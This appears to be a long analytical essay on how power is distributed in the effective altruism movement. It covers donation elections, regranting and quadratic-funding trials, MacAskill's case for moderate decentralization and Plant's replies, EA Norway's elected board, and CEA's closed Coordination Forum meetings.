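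Power was also uneven among the regranters. More than half had made no grants by June, while some had spent their whole budgets and received more. Eleven large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million total. FTX Future Fund staff tended to choose regranters without easy access to money, and did not plan to publish their names. Keeping the names secret protected regranters from a flood of requests and from applicants who would tailor projects to their tastes, but it also favored applicants who already knew a regranter.

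The program reached projects that a small staff would have missed, and it took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call for applications. These are good reasons to copy it, and Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, did so in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. But regranting lets a fund delegate grant decisions, whereas Cremer had asked for a way for members to hold funds to account.

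### Elections on the EA Forum

Starting in 2023, the EA Forum held yearly donation elections. Users paid into a shared fund and then voted on which charities should receive it.

| Year | Voters | Paid out | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities, EA Animal Welfare Fund |
| 2024 | 485 | $25,599 | Rethink Priorities, EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
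| 2025 | 314 | $15,213 | EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project, Against Malaria Foundation |

The organizers dealt with the membership problem by letting anyone vote who had opened a forum account before the announcement. *Donation Election Fund* explains that voters did not have to donate and that donating did not give them extra votes. In 2025, only 44 people donated. CEA matched the first $5,000. Its staff kept some control by reserving the right, in EA Forum's *Vote in the Donation Election 2024* (2024), to remove a candidate "for any reason".

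Voters divided points among the charities in 2023 but ranked them from 2024. The organizers repeatedly eliminated the charity with the fewest first-place votes and passed those ballots to each voter's next choice until three charities remained, a method that favored charities with broad support. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) shows that Rethink Priorities, a research group, won with only 32 first-place votes, while the Against Malaria Foundation lost with 44 and PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, lost with 43. Of the 44 voters who ranked every charity, ten put PauseAI US last, though a donor acting alone could still have funded it.

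The results also count against Moskovitz's fear that people would drift toward popular causes. Voters twice chose a charity that tries to make the deaths of farmed shrimp less painful. The foundation that channels his and Cari Tuna's money, the members' largest funder, had by then withdrawn from shrimp welfare. But the community's fund was too small to give anyone much reason to capture it, and forum users are not typical voters. Even a supporter who paid into the fund wrote in *Where did you donate this year* that an election should decide at most about 1 percent of their giving.

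### A $200,000 trial

The closest thing to Cremer's small pots came in August 2024, when Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* offered effective altruists $100 each to give to community projects. They could get another $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, including pledging a tenth of their income, organizing a local group or working full-time for one of the movement's organizations. This part of the money was capped at $100,000 and given out first come, first served. One couple spent three "date nights" sorting the projects into yes, no and maybe, and published their notes in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*.

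Another $100,000 went to matching these gifts by a rule called quadratic funding, which rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. If a project receives gifts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its share of the match is proportional to

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

A single gift of $400 scores 400. Four gifts of $100 score 1,600, and sixteen gifts of $25 score 6,400, although the total is $400 each time. The rule lets a widely used project beat one with a single wealthy donor, but a donor can also quadruple a gift's score by splitting it equally among four accounts.

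Manifund relied on people's own reports of their involvement and quickly checked that the people existed. It was not very worried about cheating because the sums were small, nobody could withdraw the money for themselves, and it could change the rules if people abused them. Those safeguards would be much weaker with $200 million at stake. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants and 79 grants. The matching payments included $2,566 to 80,000 Hours and $29 to a project called "Democratising charity evaluations".

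The trial also repeated a weakness that FTX had exposed. Participants chose the recipients but did not know who the donor was, and had to rely on a few well-connected people who did. One reader objected that groups taking the money would have to trust Manifund's judgment of the donor, and that this was the wrong lesson to draw from FTX. Another, who knew who had funded Manifund's earlier regranting program, vouched for that person.

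### The large budgets

Neither the elections nor Manifund's trial took binding control from a large donor. Voters on the forum allocated about $76,000 over three years, and the $200,000 in Manifund's round came from someone who had volunteered it for that purpose. Moskovitz had declined in 2023 to commit large sums to a vote. A private arrangement could exist elsewhere, but the best-known public trials fell far short of Cremer's five-year goal.

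The argument revived when members began to expect large donations from employees of AI companies. In December 2025, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) pointed to a possible stock-market listing of the AI company Anthropic, where many staff planned to donate to the movement's causes. Manifund later ran an essay contest on which mechanisms and organizations should direct the new money, and published the winners in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. If new donors wanted a binding vote or assembly, they could adopt one more easily than Open Philanthropy could, because they have no grantmaking staff to displace.

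## William MacAskill's case for moderate decentralization, and the replies

In June 2023, five months after Dustin Moskovitz explained why he would not put his grants to a vote, William MacAskill published a long post on the EA Forum about who makes decisions in effective altruism. He argued that the movement should become somewhat less centralized, with more donors, more separate organizations and less waiting for permission, but he did not suggest giving members a vote. He called the question very hard and expected to have made mistakes. Some critics disputed his description of the facts more than his advice.

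### Who held power in mid-2023

MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70 percent of the money for movement-building projects such as conferences, student groups and career advice. Anyone who wanted $1 million a year or more for such a project probably needed Open Philanthropy's support.

He took the figure from another member's tally of known grants since 2012, leaving out the FTX Future Fund because it no longer existed. That member corrected the tally a month later, after private donors shared their records and readers noticed missing grants. The total rose from $245 million to about $290 million, but Open Philanthropy's direct grants still made up about 69 percent of the money that had not come from the Future Fund. CEARCH, a group that researches which causes deserve funding, later counted a wider range of work and found that Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of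 about $419 million, or 71 percent, from 2021 to 2023. These shares understate its influence, because it was also a major donor to EA Funds, one of the next largest funders.

Any such percentage depends on which donors one counts. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) suspected that most "EA funding" comes from grantmakers that the tallies leave out, since charities were doing evidence-based work on global health before the movement existed. That is plausible for global health but much less so for movement-building, which few outsiders have any reason to fund.

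The rest of MacAskill's description also suggested a small group of leaders. Most movement-building work took place within the two EV charities. He named 17 people, including himself, who would belong on any list of senior figures, and all of them had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at EV. They talked to each other fairly regularly, and in most years about 30 senior people met at the invite-only Coordination Forum.

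But none of them was in charge. MacAskill pointed out that no one owns a trademark on "effective altruism". The main organizations made their own plans, and some had been founded to compete with others. Two members set up the Global Challenges Project because they thought CEA was serving some student groups badly. Another group started Probably Good because they thought 80,000 Hours was lacking in important ways, and 80,000 Hours encouraged them. These examples show that the established organizations tolerated rivals, but both rivals got money from Open Philanthropy, so they are weaker evidence that a project could succeed without its approval.

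### A "do-ocracy" that looked like a company

MacAskill thought the best word for this arrangement was "do-ocracy", a system in which whoever takes on a task decides how to do it. People in effective altruism had that freedom but were expected to consult others and consider how their projects might affect the rest of the movement.

MacAskill wrote that whether something happened often depended on whether anybody had tried to make it happen. Gaps were usually not the result of a decision by better-informed people, though a member who noticed one might assume so. Calls for "EA" to do something achieved nothing unless they named a person or project that could do it. When something went wrong, often nobody had been responsible for preventing it. MacAskill was nervous about publishing this last point because he expected readers to think that the leaders were disowning responsibility.

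MacAskill tried to explain the disagreement with the example of a child drowning in a pond. A lifeguard has formally accepted responsibility for the child, while a passer-by who wades in has only tried to help. He thought members often treated organizations as lifeguards when they were closer to passers-by. An organization would take on a neglected problem and do a passable job, then face complaints about duties it had never accepted. He made an exception for cases where a helper keeps other people from helping, which he called "blocking-responsibility".

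The exception may apply to much of what CEA did. Donors have little reason to pay for a second global conference or a second main discussion site when the first already works, so whoever runs the first one discourages alternatives, even unintentionally. It is reasonable to expect more of that organization than of one that is uninvolved.

MacAskill concluded that the movement was in "the worst of both worlds". Many people believed it had a headquarters, so they left problems for it to solve and blamed it for everything, but the movement lacked the clear decisions and tight coordination that a real headquarters can provide. One commenter wondered whether the movement might have the best of both worlds, since its organizations shared research and advice freely while anyone could start something new without bureaucracy.

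Other readers recognized the confusion. One long-standing member had been slow to notice that people now saw "this bunch of uncertain, scrappy, loosely coordinated students" as a powerful establishment. A member who had joined around 2020 said that large organizations with broad missions already existed, and that their standards seemed so high that a newcomer's merely decent project might find no users.

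### Five kinds of centralization

MacAskill rated effective altruism on five separate dimensions because he thought it was a mistake to place a movement at a single point between anarchy and dictatorship.

| Dimension | What it measures | MacAskill's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far a few people determine what the group does, and whether they control its resources | In the middle |
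| Ownership | Whether anyone legally owns the name or ideas | Very decentralized |
| Membership | How hard it is to join, leave or be excluded | Fairly decentralized |
| Information flow | Whether information also travels upward and between ordinary members | Fairly decentralized |
| Culture | Whether people feel free to think and act for themselves | In the middle |

He divided decision-making power further, into authority, deference and persuasion. Suppose the organizer of a local group cancels an event after a call from CEA. If she cancels because CEA would otherwise cut her grant, CEA has used authority. If she trusts its judgment without knowing its reasons, she has deferred. If she hears the reasons and finds them convincing, CEA has persuaded her. MacAskill thought authority was rare in effective altruism and deference fairly common, especially when people chose which problem to work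 on. He wanted more persuasion and less deference, though he expected some deference to remain.

These categories are useful, but it can be hard to tell from outside which one applies. By MacAskill's definition, a funder has authority only if it would actually punish disobedience. A grantee who doesn't know whether it would may obey anyway, or may act as if a funder had given an order when none had, as did the scholars who tried to stop Carla Zoe Cremer's paper.

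In the comments, two members argued over a deliberately trivial example. A Boston meetup organizer said that if one of MacAskill's 17 senior figures demanded that he serve potatoes, he would only be confused. But if that person influenced CEA's official guidance on meetup food, and it recommended potatoes, he might well serve them because he trusted the people who wrote it. The senior figure replied that such guidance would draw many complaints and that the organizer could still hold a meetup without potatoes. Both were probably right, but someone choosing a career in AI safety has much more reason to rely on official advice than someone planning a meal.

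MacAskill compared effective altruism's overall centralization to that of most social movements and of loosely organized religions such as Protestantism. One commenter placed it a few steps closer to the centralized end, between the Scouts and national sports associations. The commenter thought MacAskill's ratings made the movement seem less centralized than it was, because a group's overall centralization depends mostly on its most concentrated dimension, especially if that is control of resources. For example, if anyone in a town may open a shop but one landlord owns 70 percent of the premises, the freedom to open a shop does not offset the landlord's power.

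### Reasons for and against a stronger center

MacAskill listed about as many arguments for centralizing further as against. If a member behaves badly or accepts money from a disreputable donor, the public will blame effective altruism as a whole, so there is a case for somebody to act on the movement's behalf. A central body can also prevent duplicated work and keep careless projects from using the name. And some concentration may be unavoidable, because wealth and fame are so unequal that one or two donors and a few public figures will probably dominate. A commenter doubted that concentrated funding was unavoidable, since most charitable donations do not come from billionaires. The movement's dependence on them may reflect unusual luck in recruiting them, and that luck could change.

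Economics offers limited help in deciding how centralized effective altruism should be. In a market, a shortage raises the price, which leads producers to make more without anyone planning it. Charities usually give their services to people who don't pay for them, so donors can't use prices to see what is scarce, and the standard case for free markets applies poorly. The standard case for government also applies poorly, because no central body in effective altruism could tax members or enforce its rules.

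MacAskill's arguments for decentralization included that people close to a country or problem usually understand it better than a distant office does, that competition makes organizations improve, and that a movement with one main organization could collapse along with it. He also worried about ossification, in which a movement's early views become so established that later members can't reason their way out of them. He had seen something like it in climate economics, where researchers kept using a type of model he considered inadequate. One explanation he had heard was that the field's first prominent economist had pioneered it. In effective altruism, people who reject the founders' priorities may leave, so agreement among those who stay can look like evidence that the founders were right.

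MacAskill gave most weight to two arguments for centralization: the need to deal with bad actors, and the greater difficulty of centralizing a movement than of decentralizing one. His main arguments against it were the risk of ossification, the value of competition and, above all, his belief that further centralization was hardly possible. Nobody can dismiss a person from effective altruism, and it was hard to think of anyone with the ability, desire and legitimacy to lead it.

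If centralizing a movement is very hard, there is little point in trying, but there is also good reason to keep whatever useful coordination it already has. The difficulty therefore supports leaving things as they are at least as much as it supports decentralizing. MacAskill's case for change rests mainly on his arguments about ossification and competition.

Some readers also doubted that centralizing was so difficult. One listed several easy ways to do it, such as drawing most money from one source, declaring certain materials official, holding invite-only meetings of leaders and spreading important information privately. While writing the list, she realized that the movement was already doing most of them. Another thought of 17 steps in five minutes but kept them private because he wasn't sure he wanted more centralized power. MacAskill replied that somebody would still have to want to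 go further. That is true of formal leadership, but informal influence can accumulate without anyone seeking it.

### Five judges and a harmful project

MacAskill also counted the unilateralist's curse as a reason for coordination. The curse arises when each member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

Suppose five people independently judge a project that would in fact do harm, and each has a 20 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If any of them may launch it alone, it stays on the shelf only when all five judge correctly. The chance that it goes ahead is

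1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If they need a majority, at least three of the five have to make the same mistake. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five and five ways to pick four, so the chance falls to

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

Bostrom and colleagues explain that a majority vote in effect follows the group's median estimate, so one extreme optimist cannot change the result. If five people value a project at −4, −3, −1, 1 and 10, the average is slightly above zero because of the 10, but the median is −1, and the project loses three votes to two. MacAskill described this rule as the ideal behind the movement's custom of consulting widely, though he was unsure how closely people followed it or how well such simple models fit real decisions.

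The vote protects the group only if its members think for themselves. If four of the five copy the fifth, only one person is judging, and the harmful project goes ahead 20 percent of the time. With one copier, the majority approves the project about 10 percent of the time. With two, the risk is already back to 20 percent, because the copiers and the person they copy hold three of the five votes, so the two members still judging independently can't change the result.

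Deference is still safer than letting each member act independently, which has a 67 percent chance of ending badly. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a silly rule under which only the tallest person in the group may decide. The rule removes the bias toward action but leaves the group exposed to that person's errors. A movement that trusts one respected figure is in a similar position, though its members presumably have better reasons for choosing that figure.

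An even more cautious rule would let any one of the five block a project. A harmful project would then go ahead only if all five misjudged it, which would happen about once in 3,000 times. But if each person has a 20 percent chance of thinking a good project harmful, all five would approve it only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the time, so the veto would stop about two out of three good projects.

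| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 67% | More than 99.9% |
| A majority must approve | 6% | 94% |
| Everyone copies one judge | 20% | 80% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.03% | 33% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In effective altruism, the custom of consulting widely works like a majority vote, but it becomes a veto if one prominent critic can deter a project's founders or if they can't begin without a particular funder. MacAskill thought people sometimes feared unilateral action even when the fear made no sense.

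Majority rule does best in the table overall, but it is not always the best choice. If half of all proposals are harmful, letting anyone act alone produces a few more good projects than a majority vote, but also more harm. It is the better rule only if a typical good project does about 11 times as much good as a typical harmful one does damage. That could be true of cheap experiments, where the worst outcome is some wasted money, but it is less plausible for research that might help someone build a dangerous technology.

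Some historical evidence favors acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede it is unclear whether people in the past would have done better by conforming, since mavericks started much of what is now considered progress. They suggest that successful mavericks may just be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so obedient that a push toward independence helped. If the second explanation is right, the right amount of conformity depends on how conformist a group already is. MacAskill described effective altruists as open to contrary opinions but anxious about how others would judge them, so more pressure to conform might harm them.

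Separate organizations could counter the unilateralist's curse without anyone having authority over them, either by voting among themselves or by following a shared rule. In another model, Bostrom and colleagues derive such a rule for people who can't communicate at all. Each should act only if a project looks better than some minimum, and the minimum should rise with the number of people who could act. If a typical error in judging a project's value has a size of 1, the minimum is 0 for someone alone, 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four.

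### What MacAskill recommended

MacAskill's preferred model was an academic field. Analytic philosophers disagree about nearly everything and have no leader, but they share journals, conferences, a job board and an encyclopedia. Most of these exist because somebody noticed that a service was missing and provided it, and other philosophers found it useful. One philosopher working alone started an influential ranking of graduate programs. MacAskill did not think effective altruism should copy philosophy exactly, but the example showed that a community can share services without being centrally controlled.

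He was therefore most enthusiastic about centralizing services, such as a guide to the movement's organizations, a journal or magazine, training for future leaders, or a group to watch for major risks to the movement. But he wanted the movement to decentralize in other ways. He thought organizations should explain repeatedly what they were and were not responsible for, and more people should become well known as advocates. He also thought members should celebrate those who reached unusual conclusions, provided their work was clearly not harmful. He expected about half of EV's projects to become independent over the next year or two, and he planned to leave the board of its British charity himself.

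MacAskill was less sure about splitting up or renaming CEA, and thought a new director should decide. He also considered renaming the EA Forum, because outsiders took posts there as the movement's official opinion, and semi-seriously proposed "MoreGood". A new name would correct that misunderstanding without changing how much power the people who run the site have.

On funding, MacAskill wanted more large donors, a new regranting program and more small donations. Small donors could have more influence than the size of their gifts suggests because Open Philanthropy limited its share of some organizations' budgets. If it would pay at most half, for example, every $10,000 from other donors would let a group accept another $10,000 from Open Philanthropy. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies since the beginning of 2023, including the Meta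 Charity Funders, a circle of donors who support movement-building. But the number of funders can grow without changing who supplies most of the money, and he did not expect any new donor to match Open Philanthropy in this area.

MacAskill also promised to distance himself from the idea that he was the face of effective altruism. For the time being, he would not give opening or closing talks at its main conferences and would help other public figures. One reader found it odd that he offered advice about the movement's future without first accounting for his own part in the FTX affair. He had explained elsewhere that the firm investigating EV strongly preferred him not to publish on that subject until it had finished. His discussion of concentrated power therefore barely mentioned FTX, whose collapse had made the issue urgent.

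None of MacAskill's recommendations would have given ordinary members a formal say. Members would have had more organizations to choose from and more donors to approach, but the boards and donors would still have been accountable to the same people.

### Michael Plant's objection

Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, a charity that studies well-being, welcomed the post and agreed that the movement should decentralize. But he did not see how MacAskill's facts supported calling it only moderately centralized. One organization supplied 70 percent of the money, another controlled the main institutions, and everyone on the list of senior figures had worked for one or the other. Plant put the movement at about 8 on a scale where 10 meant one person had all the power. He gave the environmental and feminist movements a 2 or 3 because, as far as he knew, they had no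 majority funder, no single organizer of conferences and no single place for discussion.

Plant thought MacAskill had shown only that nobody was legally in charge, not that nobody was in charge in practice. He also turned MacAskill's comparison with philosophy against him. The American Philosophical Association runs conferences but controls little of the field's money, and Plant believed its members elected its leaders. If unelected officials ran it and handed out 70 percent of all philosophy grants, he argued, everyone would call philosophy highly centralized.

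The forum user Michael_PJ answered that Plant was treating money as the only thing that mattered. He said effective altruism had many small organizations that set their own strategies. Open Philanthropy could threaten to stop funding any that disobeyed it, but as far as he knew, it did not control their decisions this way. He agreed that relying on one donor was bad, but the movement looked to him like a decentralized one that happened to have a dominant funder.

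Plant was describing what a funder could do, while Michael_PJ was describing what it did. Michael_PJ's point matters more day to day for an organization that already has its grant. But the funder's preferences matter to someone deciding what to start, even if it never interferes afterward. Plant said from his own experience that new kinds of projects struggled to get money or attention without a senior figure's support. A large donor replied that movement-building projects costing over $1 million could exist without Open Philanthropy, and named Longview Philanthropy. But he conceded that money was short, so other donors would probably fund a new project partly by giving less to existing ones.

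Commenters who had run local groups gave conflicting reports of CEA's support. One said every organizer she talked to described CEA as controlling and its money as coming with many conditions. Two others, one of whom had helped run a student group in Norway, had found its support generous and nearly unconditional. These accounts could all be true if CEA treated groups differently, and none of the commenters claimed to have surveyed the groups.

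### Does democracy decentralize?

Plant's main proposal was to turn CEA into a society whose members would pay a fee and elect its trustees. He distinguished a central function, which everyone uses, from central control. A movement may need only one main conference, he argued, but members should have a say in who runs it because they can't easily go elsewhere. He did not want the members to control Open Philanthropy's money. He had applied to join EV's board, stating in his application that he wanted to explore such reforms, but did not reach the first stage.

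Several readers objected that this would not decentralize anything. Michael_PJ pointed to open-source software, where volunteers around the world write programs that anyone may copy and change. It is extremely decentralized but, in his view, has essentially no democracy. Another commenter noted that representative institutions historically helped states centralize by making cities easier to tax. An elected CEA might likewise gain power by claiming to speak for the whole movement.

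Plant largely accepted this. He thought CEA already led the movement in practice and would go on doing so, and he wanted its leadership to be legitimate. His elections would change who controls a central organization, while MacAskill's new donors and independent projects would reduce how much of the movement it controls. Plant's proposal is better suited to removing bad leaders, but MacAskill's is better suited to preventing ossification, since a majority of like-minded voters could entrench the founders' views as firmly as a board could.

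One commenter raised a more practical obstacle, arguing that membership fees would cover only a small part of CEA's costs. An elected board would still have to please its big donors, who could otherwise hire someone else to run conferences. The co-director of the movement's Dutch organization was more hopeful about national groups. He had visited a 200-year-old literary society in Newcastle whose more than 1,000 members each paid £150 a year. That income of at least £150,000 would fund a small national office, but not an international organization with a budget in the millions.

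### The elected board of EA Norway

Plant had written that effective altruism contained no democratic elements. Another reader cited EA Norway, the movement's national organization there, as a counterexample, and Plant replied that he knew of it but considered it an exception.

Its highest authority is an annual general assembly, open to everyone who has paid the membership fee. Members elect the board, approve the accounts and annual report, and can change the organization's statutes. They can also pass resolutions asking the board to look into something before the next assembly. The board sets a strategy, usually for three years, and the executive director carries it out and reports on progress. Members can read edited minutes of board meetings. They also elect community representatives, who hear complaints and may hold no other position in the organization. *Don’t Panic About Democracy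 in EA* describes the head of the organization as accountable to the elected board, which is accountable to the paying members.

However, EA Norway was not financially independent. A former executive director wrote that, between 2018 and 2021, fees roughly covered the cost of the assembly and most of the budget came from a CEA grant. Open Philanthropy was CEA's main funder, so much of the money originally came from the same donor as everyone else's. But the board raised the director's salary from private donors. If it refused to follow CEA's guidelines, it could return what was left of the grant and still have one employee. It never did so, though it argued with CEA openly and pushed for some changes. The separately funded salary may matter more than the members' election of the board, because it allowed the board to refuse CEA's terms.

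*Don't Panic About Democracy in EA* credits EA Norway with steady funding and success in helping members with their careers and donations, and reports that other Nordic groups work in similar ways. This shows that a small democratic organization can function well, but not that it functions better than it would with an appointed board. A former co-director of EA Germany, which has a similar structure, reported that preparing the assembly took more work than at charities without members, and that members had contributed little to major decisions. He suspected that a hand-picked board might also be better at noticing risks, because a few people can choose board members with complementary skills.

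*Debate Poll*, a 2025 forum thread on whether members should elect some of the movement's leaders, raised further problems. A participant who had talked to Nordic groups was surprised that members had to travel to one place to vote, which favors people who live nearby. Some of the elected contact people who handle complaints also had little experience because they had held the job for less than a year, which is a real drawback when complaints may involve serious misconduct.

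Another participant answered the objection that nobody can say who should get a vote by pointing to the US Chess Federation, which lets almost anyone join for a fee and doesn't worry that checkers players will take it over. The participant conceded that the problem is much harder for an organization that gives away large sums. That difference makes Plant's plan for CEA easier to defend than a vote on Moskovitz's grants, as long as CEA mainly runs events and a website.

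In the same thread, *Debate Poll*, James Herbert proposed extending the Norwegian model to the international level. Members would elect the boards of their national organizations, which would send delegates to an international assembly, and the assembly would elect the board of CEA. The delegates could replace trustees they no longer trusted, but unless the new board found other donors, Open Philanthropy would still decide how much CEA could spend.

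## The closed meetings of organization heads

James Herbert's plan would have given effective altruism an international assembly of elected delegates. The closest thing it already had was a private retreat that CEA held about once a year for a few dozen people who ran the movement's organizations, distributed its grants or advised its donors. CEA chose the guests, and for years outsiders learned little about who they were.

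### From "Leaders" to "Coordination"

The meeting began in 2016 as the Leaders Forum. CEA invited about 100 people, 62 came, and the program had no particular theme. From 2017 the guest list was shorter and the meeting concentrated on the health and direction of the movement. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Meta Coordination Forum*, CEA renamed the meeting Coordination Forum in 2020, to stress "coordination and decision-making" instead of leadership, and Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. Effective altruists use "meta" for work on the movement, such as recruiting and fundraising, as opposed to direct work on a problem such as malaria or AI safety.

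The 2020 change followed an argument about the old name. In November 2019, CEA published a survey of the people it had invited that year, naming 13 organizations where respondents worked but no individuals. A reader listed some other organizations and asked which of them had sent someone. Aaron Gertler, the CEA employee who had written up the results, planned to answer yes or no for each, but one organization asked him not to. He then answered for none of them, because leaving out only that organization would have identified it. He explained that some organizations worked mostly with people outside effective altruism and did not want to be publicly linked to it.

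The reader was not satisfied and thought CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or fully disclose who came. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization that had sent someone to the meeting, replied that an all-or-nothing rule would only stop CEA from sharing what it could.

Another reader examined who the respondents were. About half worked in London and 30 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly at organizations concerned with the long-term future, especially AI. Almost no groups working on global poverty were represented. The survey had asked how the movement should divide its resources, and respondents wanted roughly 30 percent to go to AI. CEA would probably have published a different number if it had invited different people.

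Max Dalton, who ran CEA, agreed with much of this. By his account, Amy Labenz, who organized the event, drew up a long list of possible invitees with suggestions from outside advisers. She, Dalton and a colleague, Julia Wise, then voted yes, no or maybe on each name, and Labenz made the final choice. Dalton expected this process to favor people the three already knew. He thought "Leaders Forum" was probably a mistaken name, since the group was just people CEA staff found it useful to bring together. He also admitted that CEA had sometimes promoted longtermism in underhand ways, which he said made suspicion reasonable.

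Overwork may have contributed to the informality. CEA acknowledges in *Our mistakes* that it took on too many projects in those years. At the start of 2019, its 20 staff were running the Leaders Forum and nine other substantial programs.

### Questions after the collapse

The last forum before FTX failed took place in July 2022. On 16 November, five days after the bankruptcy filing, a committee member of EA Oxford publicly asked the movement's leaders ten questions. The member first asked who attended the Coordination Forum, who chose them, what they decided, how this affected the movement, and whether CEA was keeping the names secret on purpose.

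Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong and had attended several times, answered that the last two forums he went to had no official agenda. People wrote memos, added sessions to a shared schedule and chose whom to talk to. As far as he could tell, the attendees, who were active in community-building and seemed to get along with one another, made almost no decisions. They mainly built trust and worked through difficult disagreements.

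Requiring attendees to get along is sensible for a retreat, but it makes the meeting less likely to catch problems early, because someone who has fallen out with a prominent figure may be the person with something to report about them. Complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried had circulated privately since 2018, and a confidential meeting of senior people would have been a fairly safe place to raise them. Whether anyone did so in July 2022 is not public.

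### The guest list of September 2023

The first forum after the collapse met in the Bay Area in late September 2023. This time CEA described it beforehand, in *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023). It was meant to help key people in meta work plan better for the next two years. They would hear from experts on the main cause areas, debate disputed questions of strategy, and learn when to trust one another. CEA did not expect them to agree on a single strategy.

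CEA expected 43 people to attend and publicly named 31 of them; the other 12 preferred not to be listed. The 31 included William MacAskill; Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy; Zach Robinson, who would soon become CEA's chief executive; and Nick Beckstead, who had been running the FTX Foundation ten months earlier. CEA stressed that an invitation did not prove that someone was trustworthy.

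Staff drew up the invitation list in consultation with Claire Zabel and James Snowden, and took suggestions from the first people they invited. They wanted a group roughly representative of the meta work under way. Zabel and Snowden both worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded most of that work. A group that represents existing projects will also reflect the preferences of their funders, and letting early invitees suggest others tends to bring in people they know.

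CEA was unusually frank about the forum's influence. It said that members could easily overestimate the event's importance, but that CEA had an interest in playing it down to avoid scrutiny. It also conceded that closer ties among attendees might end up "further entrenching their roles". That could happen without favoritism. A director who spends several days with the main funders learns what they want and which projects nobody has taken on. The director's next proposal is then likely to be better informed than an outsider's, which gives CEA more reason to invite the director again.

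### Who owns which project

CEA described the forum as "not a collective decision-making body". It said that each attendee would decide independently what to do, and that most would change their plans only slightly. The description was accurate in the strict sense that nobody there could give orders to another organization.

Yet CEA planned a session near the end of the event in which attendees would rank proposed projects, discuss them and assign owners to the best ones. They would thus jointly judge what the movement needed and decide who would try to provide it. In a footnote, CEA referred to "decisions made at the event", which it expected to have effects for months.

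The session probably constrained outsiders more than attendees. Attendees who volunteered to own a project could drop it a week later without penalty, but an outsider with the same idea might give up after hearing from a funder that somebody was already working on it. Privately assigning ownership among 43 people can easily create what MacAskill had called "blocking-responsibility" three months earlier.

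Attendees could also end up moving in the same direction without a vote. In an anonymous survey before the event, CEA asked them how much their organization's priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to CEA. If most people at a meeting already plan around one funder, that funder's staff can influence them a great deal just by describing what they hope to support. Only 23 of the 45 people who received the survey answered, and it measured their organizations' habits, not what happened at the forum. Still, it suggests that the important relationship was with the funder, and that CEA mattered mostly as the host.

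### Who was missing

Herbert, who co-directed the movement's Dutch organization, noticed that nobody on the public list was running a national or city group. He thought this was a missed opportunity, though he acknowledged that his job might bias him. The list did include Rob Gledhill, who headed the CEA team that supports local groups, and several others who had previously organized groups.

A CEA organizer replied that the team had invited a few people from local groups, some of whom were not on the public list, but might have got the balance wrong. The organizer's two public examples were Anne Schulze, who worked for a German organization that raises money for effective charities, and Kuhan Jeyapragasan. Jeyapragasan wrote in the thread that he worked with students at MIT and Harvard, mostly on AI safety, and agreed that this was quite different from running a regional group.

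A regional organizer called Rocky explained that CEA was losing the perspective of people who ran regional groups. By 2023 dozens of people did this full-time. They talked to members at every stage of involvement, heard complaints early, and constantly compared notes. Rocky thought their shared outlook had changed so much in the previous few months that nobody who had left the work could represent it. That is plausible for members' trust in the leadership so soon after FTX collapsed, though it sounds exaggerated for most other subjects.

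One reader could find only two people on the list who had built communities in non-English-speaking countries, where about 40 percent of respondents to the movement's 2022 survey lived. Another found only one person who worked mainly on animal welfare, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, and named five organizations that could have sent somebody. CEA's defenders answered that the forum was for people whose work spanned several causes, and that it had also left out many people who recruited for AI safety.

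That reply explains why the number was low, but the imbalance still matters. In their own survey, the attendees thought on average that 12 percent of the movement's resources should go to animals. In a group of 43, that proportion would be about five people from animal welfare. Some of the 12 unnamed guests may have worked in the field, so another drawback of leaving names off was that CEA could not fully answer criticism of the list without identifying people who had asked it not to.

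### Delegates, lots and a second forum

Rocky and Herbert suggested letting the organizers of local groups elect one or two delegates from among themselves. The electorate could be everyone who held a grant for running a group. This avoids Dustin Moskovitz's problem of defining the electorate, because grantmakers keep lists of their grantees. But the funders would then decide who could vote. A delegate whose salary comes from CEA may also hesitate to criticize CEA in front of Open Philanthropy.

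Herbert's alternative was to pick group organizers by lot. Another reader, unsure about the idea, imagined a few randomly chosen members joining for part of the event. Even a small random sample would reach people CEA's staff did not know. If 40 percent of members live outside the English-speaking world, two people chosen at random will include at least one such member 64 percent of the time, and five people will 92 percent of the time. But ordinary members would arrive without staff, budgets or much background, so they could hardly take ownership of a project, though they could tell the others what was going wrong.

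In an OECD study of nearly 300 public deliberations, citizens needed at least four days on average to produce detailed recommendations on a complicated policy. Shorter meetings produced considered opinions but little detail. A retreat of a few days with a few lay guests would be closer to these shorter meetings, and the guests would be badly outnumbered.

Vaidehi Agarwalla, another community-builder, proposed two meetings: one where leaders would continue to coordinate with each other, and one where they would talk with ordinary members, whose concerns would help set the agenda for the first. She distinguished decisions about the movement, such as whether to fund a group that recruits policy staff for work on AI, from decisions about the community, such as how to handle sexual misconduct. Members have a stronger claim to be heard on community decisions because they live with the results.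 She warned that a real dialogue would need full-time staff and would often be thankless.

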